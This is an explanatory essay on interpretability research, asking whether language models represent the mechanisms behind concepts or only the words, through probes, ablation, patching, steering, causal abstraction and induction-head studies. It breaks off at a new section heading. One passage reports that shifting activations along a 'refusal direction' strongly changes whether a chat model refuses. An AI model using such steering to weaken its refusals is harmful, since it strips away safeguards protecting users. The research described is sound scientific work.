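# Do language models learn the mechanism behind a concept or only the words for it?

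## The king and the word "king": four things a model might represent

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. Its developers train it to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing. The trained model can discuss monarchy, metallurgy and childbirth, though it was trained only on text, and researchers disagree about what it learns from that text. Some think it learns only statistics about words, while others think it also learns much about how the things themselves behave. The answer affects whether a model will still answer correctly about situations nobody has yet described, and whether someone who inspects its internals can hope to find what it has learned about a thing in one place.

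### From text to activations

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It receives a larger penalty when it gave less probability to the token that actually came next. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the penalty slightly. This process repeats with more text, without anyone telling the model what a king is.

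The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of "bank", whose vector comes to represent a riverside rather than a lender when "water", "mud" and "fish" are nearby. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. The model computes new activations for every text, while its weights stay fixed once training ends.

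Many researchers who study these internals work from the hypothesis that a recognisable property of the input corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which they call a feature. If *a* is the activation and *f* is a feature direction of length one, the dot product *a · f* measures how strongly the model represents the property. A layer of *N* neurons can have only *N* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *N*. A model can therefore represent far more features than it has neurons, with some interference between them. As a result, a single neuron takes part in dozens or hundreds of features and is seldom interpretable by itself. To examine features one at a time, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from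 a very large set.

### Four levels

To ask whether a model "represents kings" is to ask at least four questions at once.

The symbol is the word "king", along with other expressions for a king, such as "monarch" or "His Majesty". The material realisation is the physical king, a man made of molecules, with a certain height and weight, in a certain palace. The wider dynamics are the system he belongs to and his effects on it. He levies taxes, hears disputes and raises armies, and people who have never seen him plant different crops because of him. The root cause is whatever produces kings, in this example the conflict between farmers and bandits. Farmers store their harvest in barns, where bandits can steal it. A strongman who keeps other bandits out in return for a regular share of the grain may become king. Historians may dispute this account, but it illustrates a root cause because it would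 explain the taxes, the walls, the soldiers and the ruler's interest in a peaceful countryside.

Knowing about a king at one level does not imply knowing about him at the others. A complete inventory of a king's molecules would contain almost no information about his office, and that information would be spread so thinly across his body that losing a small part of the inventory could erase it. A chess player can use the word "king" and the piece skillfully without needing to know anything else about kings. A child may know about the crown and the throne but nothing about taxes, and a historian may be able to explain in detail where monarchies come from but not to pick the monarch out of a crowd.

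### The sceptical verdict

One sceptical position gives a different verdict at each level.

A language model certainly represents symbols, including the word "king", and an autoencoder might well find a direction that tracks passages about farmers at odds with bandits. It is doubtful that the model represents the king's material realisation. Models can continue a description of a physical event passably well, so they must use some knowledge of matter, but describing a body crossing a room takes many tokens, and that knowledge may never come together at any one of them. On this view, the model does not represent the wider dynamics at all. The phrase "the king's effect on his kingdom" produces an activation, as any phrase does, but that activation represents only the phrase. The model may also lack the root causes, representing raids, harvests and tributes as separate events without the connection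 that would let it derive one from another.

Text records a kingdom only in fragments. A tax roll lists one year's grain, a chronicle describes a siege, a ballad contains complaints about a sheriff, and each reflects some effect of the king. Scholars collect these fragments, work out what kings do and write books, which also reach the model in pieces. In training, gradient descent leaves a small trace of each piece in the model. With enough traces, the model's output can closely match real kingship, and a user can get good answers about it. The sceptic accepts all of this and denies only that the model contains a compact structure corresponding to the compact one in the world. On this view, the good answers come from many separate traces, each contributing a little.

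Another complaint is that the training objective, next-token prediction, treats earlier text as what determines later text. In a kingdom, large things determine small ones, and the harvest and the army affect a chronicler's sentence far more than his previous sentence does. In a 2024 series of posts, the pseudonymous blogger tailcalled proposed a related principle, that looking at the larger things is an important part of causal inference.

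The sceptic is right that text gives a model only fragments of evidence about kings. This makes a connected representation hard to form, but does not rule one out. Historians also work from fragments, such as tax rolls, chronicles and ballads, and they arrive at connected accounts of what kings did. The sceptic must also claim that gradient descent on prediction error accumulates fragments without connecting them, and only experiments on models trained this way can support that claim.

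### Features of text or features of the world

Autoencoders have found thousands of meaningful features in language models, but a sceptic can reply that these are features of words and passages rather than of reality. A feature for gender, for example, might govern pronouns and have no connection with eggs and sperm.

The best-known test case is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues (2024) found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz review the evidence for it in stages. The feature responds to the bridge in photographs, in several languages and under many descriptions, such as "the colored bridge in SF". It reaches its highest values only when the bridge is present in the input and responds weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks, so it is not just a feature for bridges or for famous sights. It also affects what the model says.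 When the experimenters held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its towers and cables, instead of giving its usual reply that an artificial intelligence has no physical form.

Beckmann and Queloz raise the sceptic's worry that an internal variable can correlate with the bridge without being *about* the bridge, since any system that predicts the output of a complicated process well will contain variables that correlate with those in the process. They adopt a stricter criterion from recent philosophical work, under which a feature represents a thing only if it plays a causal role in the model's behaviour towards that thing and the model's use of it explains why the model succeeds. The experiment with the amplified feature gives good evidence of the causal role.

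The experiment is weaker evidence on the sceptic's actual point. It shows only that the feature controls *talk* about the bridge, and a model with nothing beyond the symbol level would also talk about the bridge too much if someone turned up the relevant symbol. The feature's response to photographs is stronger evidence, since a photograph contains no words. But Claude 3 Sonnet takes images as well as text, so its behaviour cannot show what text alone would have taught it. Beckmann and Queloz also cite a case from Tarng and colleagues (2025) that is harder for the sceptic to explain. A feature for eyes responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley, and to the lines of drawing code that produce the eyes when run. The colon takes the place of an eye in the face without being a word for one, so the feature tracks at least something about where eyes sit among other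 things, although every input in these cases is still a string of characters.

Sparse autoencoders have problems that affect the evidence on both sides. Beckmann and Queloz note that the features an autoencoder finds may fail to carry over to new data, may split one property into several or absorb one into another, and may sometimes reflect statistical accidents. They add that researchers have already proposed remedies. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for more work on the internals of models. Disappointing results from an autoencoder are poor evidence that a model lacks connected representations, because the fault may lie in the autoencoder.

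### The case for a single reusable feature

The most interesting reply to the sceptic starts from his own account of where kings come from.

The pressure that produces kings is strong when armed strangers camp near a village with full barns, but irrelevant when the tide comes in. A model that continues a story about the village will do better if it can tell these two kinds of circumstance apart. The distinction affects whether the villagers pay tribute, build a palisade or cheer when a warlord rides in, and which words the narrator picks for him. The model could compute the threat separately for each of these predictions, but it would then need several incomplete copies of one computation, each learned from its own share of the examples. Computing the threat once, early on, and using the result in all the later computations is more efficient. So training should favor one upstream feature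 that many inferences share, and that feature should sit in a definite place in the activations.

The sceptic may well be right that the machinery for detecting the threat is scattered across the weights, and the argument does not require it to occupy one region of the network. But activations vary from text to text, as circumstances do, and a quantity that varies with circumstances is useful to the rest of the model only if the rest of the model can access it. The "definite place" can be a direction in activation space that involves every neuron in a layer, so it need not be a single neuron. Similarly, neuroscientists continue to study memory in brains even though no single cell contains a memory.

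Beckmann and Queloz's account of how features form supports part of this, the step from "useful for prediction" to "present in the activations". They argue that a model learns to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge because the distinction helps it predict tokens, and that it will never learn a distinction that doesn't. But by the same principle, training does not push a model to distinguish two mechanisms in the world if both lead people to write the same sentences.

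The weakest part of the argument is the claim that sharing wins over copying. Redundant rules of thumb may reduce the penalty so quickly that little pressure remains to merge them. Grokking is evidence that merging happens in at least some cases. In grokking, a model apparently only memorises its examples for a long stretch of training, then quite suddenly begins to handle examples it has never seen. Measures of its internal complexity typically fall at the same time, which suggests that one general procedure has replaced many stored cases. How often this happens with a subject as untidy as kingship is an open question.

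Because the four levels are distinct, a sceptic can accept that the model has a shared feature and still doubt that it represents the conflict itself. A direction that activates for both farmers and bandits may be an excellent summary of the type of passage. The reuse argument explains why one structure should serve many predictions, but not whether that structure represents the conflict or writing about the conflict. To show that it represents the conflict, someone would have to show that the feature changes as the conflict would. It should rise with the value of the stored grain and fall when the village acquires a garrison, and the predictions that depend on it should change accordingly, even in stories with an unfamiliar vocabulary.

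### Do people do any better?

If a model fails the test of representing the whole of kingship, most people probably fail it too. People remember the salient facts about a thing and work out the remoter consequences when they need them. For example, if a hundred thoughtful people were asked how something they care about came to be, then how that cause came to be, and so on for twenty-five rounds, many would arrive at the fact that the sun shines, though none of them mentions the sun when deciding what to cook. It is fair to expect something similar of a language model. The attributes that matter often should be detectable at particular places in its activations, while the endless implications of those attributes should appear only when the model runs and not be stored anywhere.

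The sceptic concedes that few people represent the whole of anything, but objects that the reply misdescribes what is missing. In the kind of world model he prefers, the source of a thing is part of the structure, so nobody has to reach it by a long chain of inference. In a company's accounts, for example, revenue from each product adds up to revenue for each category and then to the total, which divides into profit and various kinds of expense. A reader can see at once which flows are large and where they come from. A model that only steps from each moment to the next could in principle reproduce every figure without making the large flows any easier to see.

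This ideal is coherent, but it departs somewhat from the original charge. It is hard to see why a language model could not form an account-like representation while working through a problem about a company's money. The sceptic accepts that a suitable prompt might produce one, but doubts that ordinary use does. The dispute is therefore about how often the model relies on a connected structure rather than loose associations.

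### Meaning, reference and conceptual role

Linguists and philosophers have debated the same question more generally. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument against the models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between forms and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form has nothing from which to learn that relation.

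Their example is an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, write to each other through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which can never see either island, taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding patterns, and after listening for a long time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in his place. This works for small talk. It may even work when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for comments, since general encouragement is usually enough. But when a bear attacks her and she urgently asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the deception fails, because the octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick and cannot work out what would help.

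The story combines two claims. The first, about performance, is that a learner of pure form will fail when a situation differs enough from the text it was trained on. This claim can be tested, although the bear question is no longer much of a test, because a large part of the internet is now used as training data and includes plenty about bears and sticks. The second claim is about reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for. Bender and Koller base it on what the training data contain. No task score can directly refute it, because the octopus could answer the bear question perfectly and still lack the meaning of "bear" by their definition.

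In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill dispute the definition, arguing that a term's meaning comes largely from its conceptual role, which is how the corresponding internal state relates to other internal states. "Unicorn", for example, has a meaning although unicorns don't exist. On this account, "king" gets its meaning from its relations to "subject", "tax", "heir" and "revolt", and a system whose internal states stand in those relations has much of the meaning, even if it has had no contact with kings. Piantadosi and Hill claim only that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning. They also argue that researchers have to examine a model's internal states to determine what it means, because meaning depends on how those states relate to one another and can't be determined from the model's architecture, data or training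 objective.

When applied to the four levels, the conceptual-role view makes the border between the symbol and the wider dynamics less sharp than the sceptic claims. If a model's states for "king", "harvest" and "army" affect one another roughly as kings, harvests and armies do in a kingdom, it is hard to say what more a representation of the kingdom would require. But this condition is demanding, and a network that only places "king" close to "crown" and "queen" gives the word a thin role.

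### Three tiers in one model

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of connections. They distinguish three tiers of understanding by the kind of connection a model has formed, and decline to give a single verdict on all language models.

Conceptual understanding is the lowest tier. The model has a single feature that represents the many appearances of one entity or property, as the Golden Gate feature does. State-of-the-world understanding builds on this by connecting features according to contingent facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and updating the connections as the facts change. In principled understanding, the highest tier, a compact circuit (a small piece of internal machinery) links the facts through a rule, so the model no longer relies on memorising them. For kings, the first tier would be one feature for "the sovereign" and "His Majesty".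 The second would include who rules where, with an update when the old king in a story dies. The third would be a mechanism that derives both the taxes and the town walls from the threat to the harvest.

Models also use simpler mechanisms than these, which persist when better ones appear. They store some training passages word for word. They learn which short sequences of words are common, so that "dog" is a likely continuation of "The best pet is a". They learn heuristics, rules that give the right answer on some inputs without carrying out the general procedure. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a single model uses the whole range of mechanisms side by side, so researchers should ask which one handles a given task.

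The tiers describe how much a representation unifies, while the four levels describe what it represents. A model could in principle have a compact circuit that captures only a regularity of English prose, or a patchy collection of associations about real bodies and real grain. Principled understanding comes closest to a root cause, but only if the rule in the circuit is the one that operates in the world.

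### Where the predictions part

Suppose researchers find and suppress the feature that the reuse argument predicts. If many inferences use it, the model's answers about tribute, walls and private armies should change together, in the direction expected if bandits were less of a threat. If the sceptic is right, the wording of the model's passages about raids will get worse, but its answers about taxation will not change. The test has to be an intervention that changes the activations, because a probe only reads a property from them and could not distinguish these outcomes.

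The models should also differ in unfamiliar circumstances. Suppose a valley's only crop rots within a day of harvest. Nobody can store it, bandits have little to steal, and the farmer-and-bandit story implies weak kings or none. A model that can reason from the cause should reach that conclusion, and should also leave out the granaries and tax collectors without prompting. A model with disconnected events will tend to add what usually accompanies farming valleys in books, including a lord and a castle. The performance half of Bender and Koller's argument predicts the same failure, and predicts that it gets worse as the situation moves further from anything in the training text. Scholars have written about storable crops and the rise of states, so a right answer here might be recall, and a careful experiment would need a rule with no literature behind it. Piantadosi and Hill's position doesn't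 predict a particular result until someone has examined how the model's internal states relate to one another.

Beckmann and Queloz's position predicts that a model will use general rules for some questions and rote for others. The same model might handle the perishable crop by a general rule and a question about royal marriages by rote, and the fluency of its answers wouldn't reveal the difference. If so, a model that passes the test on kings may still fail it on blacksmiths, and researchers will have to look for the mechanism task by task.

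## What probes, interventions and transfer tests can show

Researchers call a representation inside a model "causal" in two senses. It may cause the model's output, so that changing it changes what the model writes. It may also represent a cause in the world. For example, a direction in the model's activations might track the threat that bandits pose to a harvest. A representation can be causal in one sense without being causal in the other.

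In chat models, the activation direction linked to refusal affects the output but does not describe how one thing causes another in the world. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found this direction by taking the difference between a model's average activations on requests it refuses and on requests it answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that shifting activations along this direction can strongly change whether a model refuses.

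Conversely, a model can represent a cause in a story without that representation affecting its answer. Suppose a model reads a story in which bandits camp near a village with full barns. Its early layers represent the threat, but its answer to a question about taxes depends entirely on the word "castle" two sentences earlier. This can easily happen, because activations can hold information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

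Experiments on activations mostly test how those activations affect the output. To learn whether a model represents a cause in the world, an experimenter has to choose examples that separate the cause from the words for it, for instance by varying the threat of raids while keeping the vocabulary the same.

### Reading a property off the activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. To build one for parts of speech, they run sentences through the model, save the activation *a* at each word, and fit a matrix *W* and a vector *b* so that

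softmax(*Wa* + *b*)

gives most of its probability to the right label. Each row of *W* belongs to one label, and its dot product with *a* (plus a constant from *b*) is that label's score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. This is a linear probe, and each row of *W* is a direction in activation space. Some researchers prefer probes with hidden layers of their own, which can pick up properties that don't lie along any direction.

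A probe's high accuracy does not establish that the model represents parts of speech, because the probe may have learned to assign them itself. The activation at "walk" contains, among other things, information about which word it is. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe could learn to match this word with the label "verb" without using its role in the sentence.

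In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check whether a probe is just memorising a label for each word. They gave every distinct word one of 45 part-of-speech labels at random, so that "walk" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. Then they trained the same kind of probe to predict the random labels. Since these labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

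On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real grammatical labels and 71.2% on the random ones. The difference, 26.0 points, is the probe's selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Because this second probe learned the random labels almost as well as the grammatical ones, its accuracy reveals little about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real labels by 0.1 points.

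Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer gave higher accuracy simply because it makes individual words easier to identify.

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), object that the control task gives each word a fixed label. This removes the ambiguity of real language, where "walk" can be a verb or a noun, and leaves a rather trivial task unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights instead of a trained one, so the score does not measure only the probe's capacity to memorise. Selectivity is therefore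 a good warning sign, but a poor measure of exactly how much the probe contributed.

The same problem arises outside grammar. A probe trained to detect "village under threat" in stories may have learned to spot the words "raid" and "torch", and researchers would need to test it on stories without those words to find out. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the model lacks the property, because the model may represent it in a form that the probe cannot detect. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes mainly to generate hypotheses for causal experiments.

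### Changing the activations

The simplest causal experiment deletes what the probe found. If *w* is the probe's direction for a yes-or-no property, the experimenter replaces the activation *a* with

*a′* = *a* − ((*a · w*) / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

and lets the model carry on from there. The new activation has no component along *w*, so the probe can no longer read the property from it. This is ablation. If the model's answers get worse, it was probably using the deleted information, although the deletion may also have damaged some other property that shared the direction.

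Unchanged answers after an intervention are harder to interpret than changed ones, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. If someone suppressed the threat feature and the model's answers about taxation by kings stayed the same, the sceptic could claim that the model never connected taxation with threats, while a defender of the shared feature could reply that the experimenter had missed a second copy.

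Patching moves a value from one run of the model to another. The experimenter runs the model on the story with bandits and records the activation's component along *w*, then sets that component to the recorded value while running the model on a peaceful version of the story. If the model now continues with palisades and tribute, the component was enough to produce those predictions in that setting. Ablation tests whether the component is necessary.

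A third technique, steering, adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activation, as in the Golden Gate and refusal experiments. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that works on one kind of text may fail on another. Steering can also disturb several features at once, or change the output by a route the model does not normally use.

A direction in a model's activations can drive its output without being a representation that the model can reuse across formats. Researchers can give a model several worked examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites, and extract a "function vector" from the outputs of certain attention heads. This vector makes the model perform the task. Opiełka and Rosenbusch (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared function vectors across formats, including open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and found that vectors for the same concept were nearly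 at right angles when they came from different formats.

They then selected attention heads by how consistently the heads encoded a concept across formats, and built "concept vectors" from those. Function vectors steered the model better when the format stayed the same, and concept vectors did better when it changed. A single successful intervention therefore cannot show that a model has one structure for a concept, because the intervention may work only in the original format. The experimenter has to repeat it in other formats.

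### Attributing an algorithm to a network

Patching tests one value at a time. Causal abstraction is a theory of when researchers can conclude from a set of such tests that a network implements a whole algorithm.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates causal abstraction with a small circuit. It has four binary inputs, *A*₁ to *A*₄. The intermediate value *B*₁ is 1 if *A*₁ and *A*₂ match and 0 otherwise, and *B*₂ does the same for *A*₃ and *A*₄. The output *C* is 1 if *B*₁ and *B*₂ match. The paper then describes a neural network that computes the same function, although no single neuron corresponds to *B*₁. One neuron has the value max(0, *A*₁ − *A*₂) and another has the value max(0, *A*₂ − *A*₁). These values are equal exactly when *A*₁ and *A*₂ match, so the two neurons together encode *B*₁.

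Researchers can test this by running the network on the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, for which the algorithm gives *B*₁ = 1, *B*₂ = 0 and *C* = 0. They then run it on 1, 0, 0, 1, where *B*₁ is 0, and copy the values of the two neurons from this second run into the first. Both intermediate values are now 0, so the algorithm predicts that *C* will become 1. They call this swap an interchange intervention, another name for patching. If the output matches the algorithm's prediction for every swap, they attribute the algorithm to the network. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps for which the prediction is correct.

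Larger networks rarely keep a value in a few identifiable neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function φ that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between runs, then apply φ⁻¹ to convert the result back to the network's original coordinates. They train φ by gradient descent to make the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's. In the standard version, φ is linear, essentially a rotation.

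Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task if φ can be any invertible function. The inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Every layer must give different activations for different inputs, and for each possible output, every layer must have some activation that leads to it. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

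If a layer produces a different activation for every input, that activation still contains the whole input in some form. An unrestricted map can recover the inputs, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and select an activation that makes the rest of the network give that answer. The network can then appear to implement the algorithm when the map is doing the computation.

Sutter and colleagues showed that gradient descent can find such maps in practice. They used Pythia, a public family of language models released with snapshots from training. In the task, a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and later describes Kristi giving something to someone. The model should complete the sentence with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the names recur in the same order or the reverse.

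With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models had not been trained on any text, so they could not have learned who gives what to whom.

A linear map gave more plausible results. Its score came close to perfect only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and it roughly tracked the model's own performance on the task over the course of training. The map is a rotation, so it can only find a value that the network already stores along some set of directions, and can't compute the answer itself. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that the network computed the answer. But using a linear map assumes that networks store information linearly, and a researcher who makes that assumption will miss anything stored in a nonlinear form.

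Linear maps can also mislead. In some of these experiments, a linear map scored higher than the model's own accuracy. *Perturbation* (Rozner and Shain, 2026) also cites earlier work in which linear searches found effective "mechanisms" in untrained models. Testing the map on new examples is a useful further check. A nonlinear map that Sutter and colleagues fitted on one set of names failed on another. A claim that a network implements an algorithm is much more believable if the map is simple, does badly on an untrained copy of the network, and still works on words not used to fit it.

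### When a readable property begins to matter

Two studies from 2026 used Pythia's snapshots to follow properties through training. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested six models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. It measured how well a probe could read the information needed for an answer, how well the model's output carried that information, and whether steering along the probe's direction improved the output.

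By step 1,000, the first snapshot tested, the probe already scored at least 0.990 at every model size, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of right from wrong. The models' own answers improved much later. In the largest model, the output's score on the same scale began at 0.524 and reached 0.909 only at the last snapshot, step 143,000.

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and snapshot, steering along the probe's direction had no clearer effect than steering by the same amount in random directions. In four of the other five, it made the answers worse, always within the first 2,000 training steps. It improved the answers only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that improvement was gone by step 16,000. About two of the 48 comparisons would be expected to pass this threshold by chance.

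Xun describes representations as becoming readable before they become causal, but the direction the probe found hardly ever became causal. Most of the larger models did eventually learn to answer, so the information must have reached their output, probably by a different route. That would illustrate how little we can infer from a readable direction about whether the model uses it.

However, the study is a single-author preprint. Xun pre-registered two hypotheses, about how the onset of control would shift with model size and with training, and the results for both were indeterminate. In the two largest models, measurement noise exceeded the largest effect in the whole study, so Xun could have missed small effects.

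Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, looked at what training itself was pushing on. At each activation they computed the gradient of the prediction loss, which indicates how small changes to the activation would raise or lower the loss. They then measured the share π of the gradient's squared length that fell within a concept's subspace, meaning the few directions that a linear probe for the concept uses. If the subspace has *k* dimensions out of *d*, a random subspace of that size would catch a share *k*/*d* on average. The raw score is

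log₂(π / (*k*/*d*))

so a subspace of 10 dimensions out of 1,000 that catches 4% of the gradient, instead of the expected 1%, scores 2. Subtracting the score for a control task with random labels gives what Wang and colleagues call Concept Energy.

One study tracked 12 concepts, including word frequency, part of speech and type of named entity, at 19 snapshots of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Concept Energy peaked before the probe's selectivity rose most steeply for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 in Pythia-1B.

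On this evidence, the loss is sensitive to a concept's directions before the concept becomes much easier to read from the activations. That fits the first step of the reuse argument, from "useful for prediction" to "present in the activations", at least for properties of language. But the order depends partly on how the changes are dated. Many of the curves have several peaks, and Wang and colleagues used the earliest. When they instead used the point where half the total energy had accumulated, energy came first for only 4 concepts, at about the same time for 5 and later for 3, in both models. They also state that Concept Energy does not show that a model relies on a concept.

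In a separate test of subject-verb agreement, they did compare these measures with behaviour. Energy and readability both changed most at around step 300, while the smaller model's grammatical judgements improved fastest at around step 1,400. As in Xun's results, readability developed well before performance.

### Transfer to a new task

A researcher can also teach the model something new, without editing its activations directly, and see what else changes. If many inferences depend on one structure, a lesson that alters the structure should affect all of them.

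Rozner and Shain fine-tune a model (continue its training) on a single odd example, such as preferring "glam" to "duck" in "A duck quacks". They then measure how much the odds of "glam" over "duck" have risen in other sentences. If the model distinguishes duck the bird from duck the food, the change should spread mainly to other sentences about the bird. With this test, researchers don't have to guess which layer or direction holds the distinction, or whether it is linear.

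One of their experiments used the ending "-er", which makes a noun from a verb in "teacher" and a comparative in "taller". They trained a model to drop the ending in one sentence, then checked which other sentences changed in the same way. In RoBERTa-large, a model that fills in missing words, the change spread mostly to words of the same kind. This pattern separated the two kinds with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. An untrained copy scored 0.52, and the change spread only where words shared a token. The method is more reliable on untrained models than alignment maps are, but the experiment still tested only a distinction between kinds of word.

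The inductive bias probe applies the same idea to world models. It fits a model to a few examples from a new task and tests whether the model extrapolates as the supposed world model would.

An experimenter could fine-tune a model on one story in which the crop rots within a day and the ruler is weak. If the model has learned how the parts of kingship are connected, its predictions about granaries, walls and tribute should also change for other valleys with perishable crops, even when the experimenter describes them in quite different words. If the predictions change only for similarly worded stories, the model has probably learned something about the wording.

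A failure to transfer is less conclusive than a success, because gradient descent may find a shortcut for the new examples during fine-tuning and leave an existing structure untouched. Even a success does not show where the structure is, so researchers still need interventions to find it. How much each test can establish also depends on the level in question.

| Level | Probe | Intervention on activations | Transfer |
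|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol: the word "king" | Can show that activations carry the word's identity or grammatical role. Cannot show that the model uses either. | Can show that a direction controls word choice. Cannot show that one direction serves every format unless researchers test several. | Can show that a change learned in one wording spreads to others. Cannot show knowledge of anything outside language. |
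| Material realisation: the man and his palace | Can show that a physical property, such as the palace's location, is readable for unfamiliar cases. Cannot separate it from whatever goes with it in text. | Can show that answers about the property depend on the stored value. Cannot show that the value is accurate. | Can show that the model applies the property to new questions. Cannot rule out recall if similar questions exist in the training text. |
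| Wider dynamics: his effect on the kingdom | Can show that the kingdom's current state is readable. Cannot show how the model updates it. | Can show that changing one part of the state changes the predicted consequences correctly. Cannot single out an algorithm if the alignment map is unrestricted. | Can show that the same rules carry over to an unfamiliar kingdom. Cannot show, by failing, that the model has no such rules. |
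| Root cause: the threat to the harvest | Can show that the presence of a threat is readable. Cannot show that the model derives anything from it. | Can show that removing the threat changes tribute, walls and armies together. Cannot separate the threat from the vocabulary of raids unless the stories do. | Can show that the model works out consequences in a case no text describes. Cannot show where in the network this happens. |

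## Copying words and copying meanings

A language model may receive "waxwing", the name of a bird, as three tokens: "w", "ax" and "wing". Neither of the first two suggests a bird. If a model represents only tokens, it must process them one at a time, and no part of its activations stands for the whole word. Whether a model represents whole words is a smaller question than whether it has learned anything about kings, and experiments on copying have given a fairly clear answer to it.

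### Two ways to copy

A person copying the phrase "the false azure in the windowpane" can read a word, remember it and write it down. If the same letters are shuffled into nonsense, the person has to copy them one by one.

Language models have components that suit the second method. Suppose "waxwing" has appeared once in a text and the model has just read another "w". An induction head is an attention head that finds the earlier "w", attends to the token after it, "ax", and makes "ax" more likely to come next. Once the model has written "ax", the same step produces "wing". This works equally well on random tokens because it uses only their order. Elhage and colleagues described these heads in 2021, and in 2022 Olsson and colleagues linked them to models' ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt.

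Copying token by token can't explain translation. "Pommes de terre" and "potatoes" break into different numbers of tokens, and no piece of the French corresponds to a piece of the English. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) proposed that models have concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word, as well as the familiar kind, which they call token induction heads.

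The idea comes from the psychology of reading. In 1966 Marshall and Newcombe described a patient who, after a brain injury, read "canary" aloud as "parrot" and "college" as "school". He could no longer read individual letters but could still get from a written word to its meaning, which suggests that readers can reach a word's meaning without going through its spelling.

### Finding the heads

Feucht and colleagues tested every attention head in four models of roughly similar size: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. The models' training data ranged from 0.3 trillion tokens for Pythia to more than 15 trillion for Llama-3.

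The test uses two prompts. The first contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a line break, then the same random tokens followed by "w" alone. A model that copies will continue with "ax". The second prompt has the same second half, but its first half is different random tokens. "Waxwing" therefore appears nowhere in it, and the model can't get "ax" by copying.

The experimenters took one head's output from the first prompt, at the last random token before the final "w", and patched it into the same place in the second prompt. The next token at that position is "w", so a head that copies one token at a time should be carrying only "w". If the patch also makes "ax" more likely one step later, the head was probably carrying the whole word. The concept-copying score of a head *h* is the average of

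*P*(*c*₂ with *h* patched) − *P*(*c*₂ without the patch)

over 1,024 multi-token names, where *c*₂ is the second token of the name. The token-copying score comes from the same procedure with random tokens in place of names, and it measures the change in the probability of the first token instead of the second.

A head could also raise the probability of "ax" by copying any list of tokens several at a time, without treating them as a word. To test for this, Feucht and colleagues measured how much each head raised the probability of the second token in random sequences. In every model, the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for names.

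The two scores mostly identify different heads. They were negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When the model is about to copy "windowpane", which is split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads attend to "ane". Earlier work had found that models tend to gather the meaning of a multi-token word at its last token, so a head that copies meanings should attend to that token.

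These scores are very small. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011 on average, about ten times as much as the next head. The scores are good enough for ranking heads, but the experimenters had to remove heads to find out how much they matter.

### What fails without each kind of head

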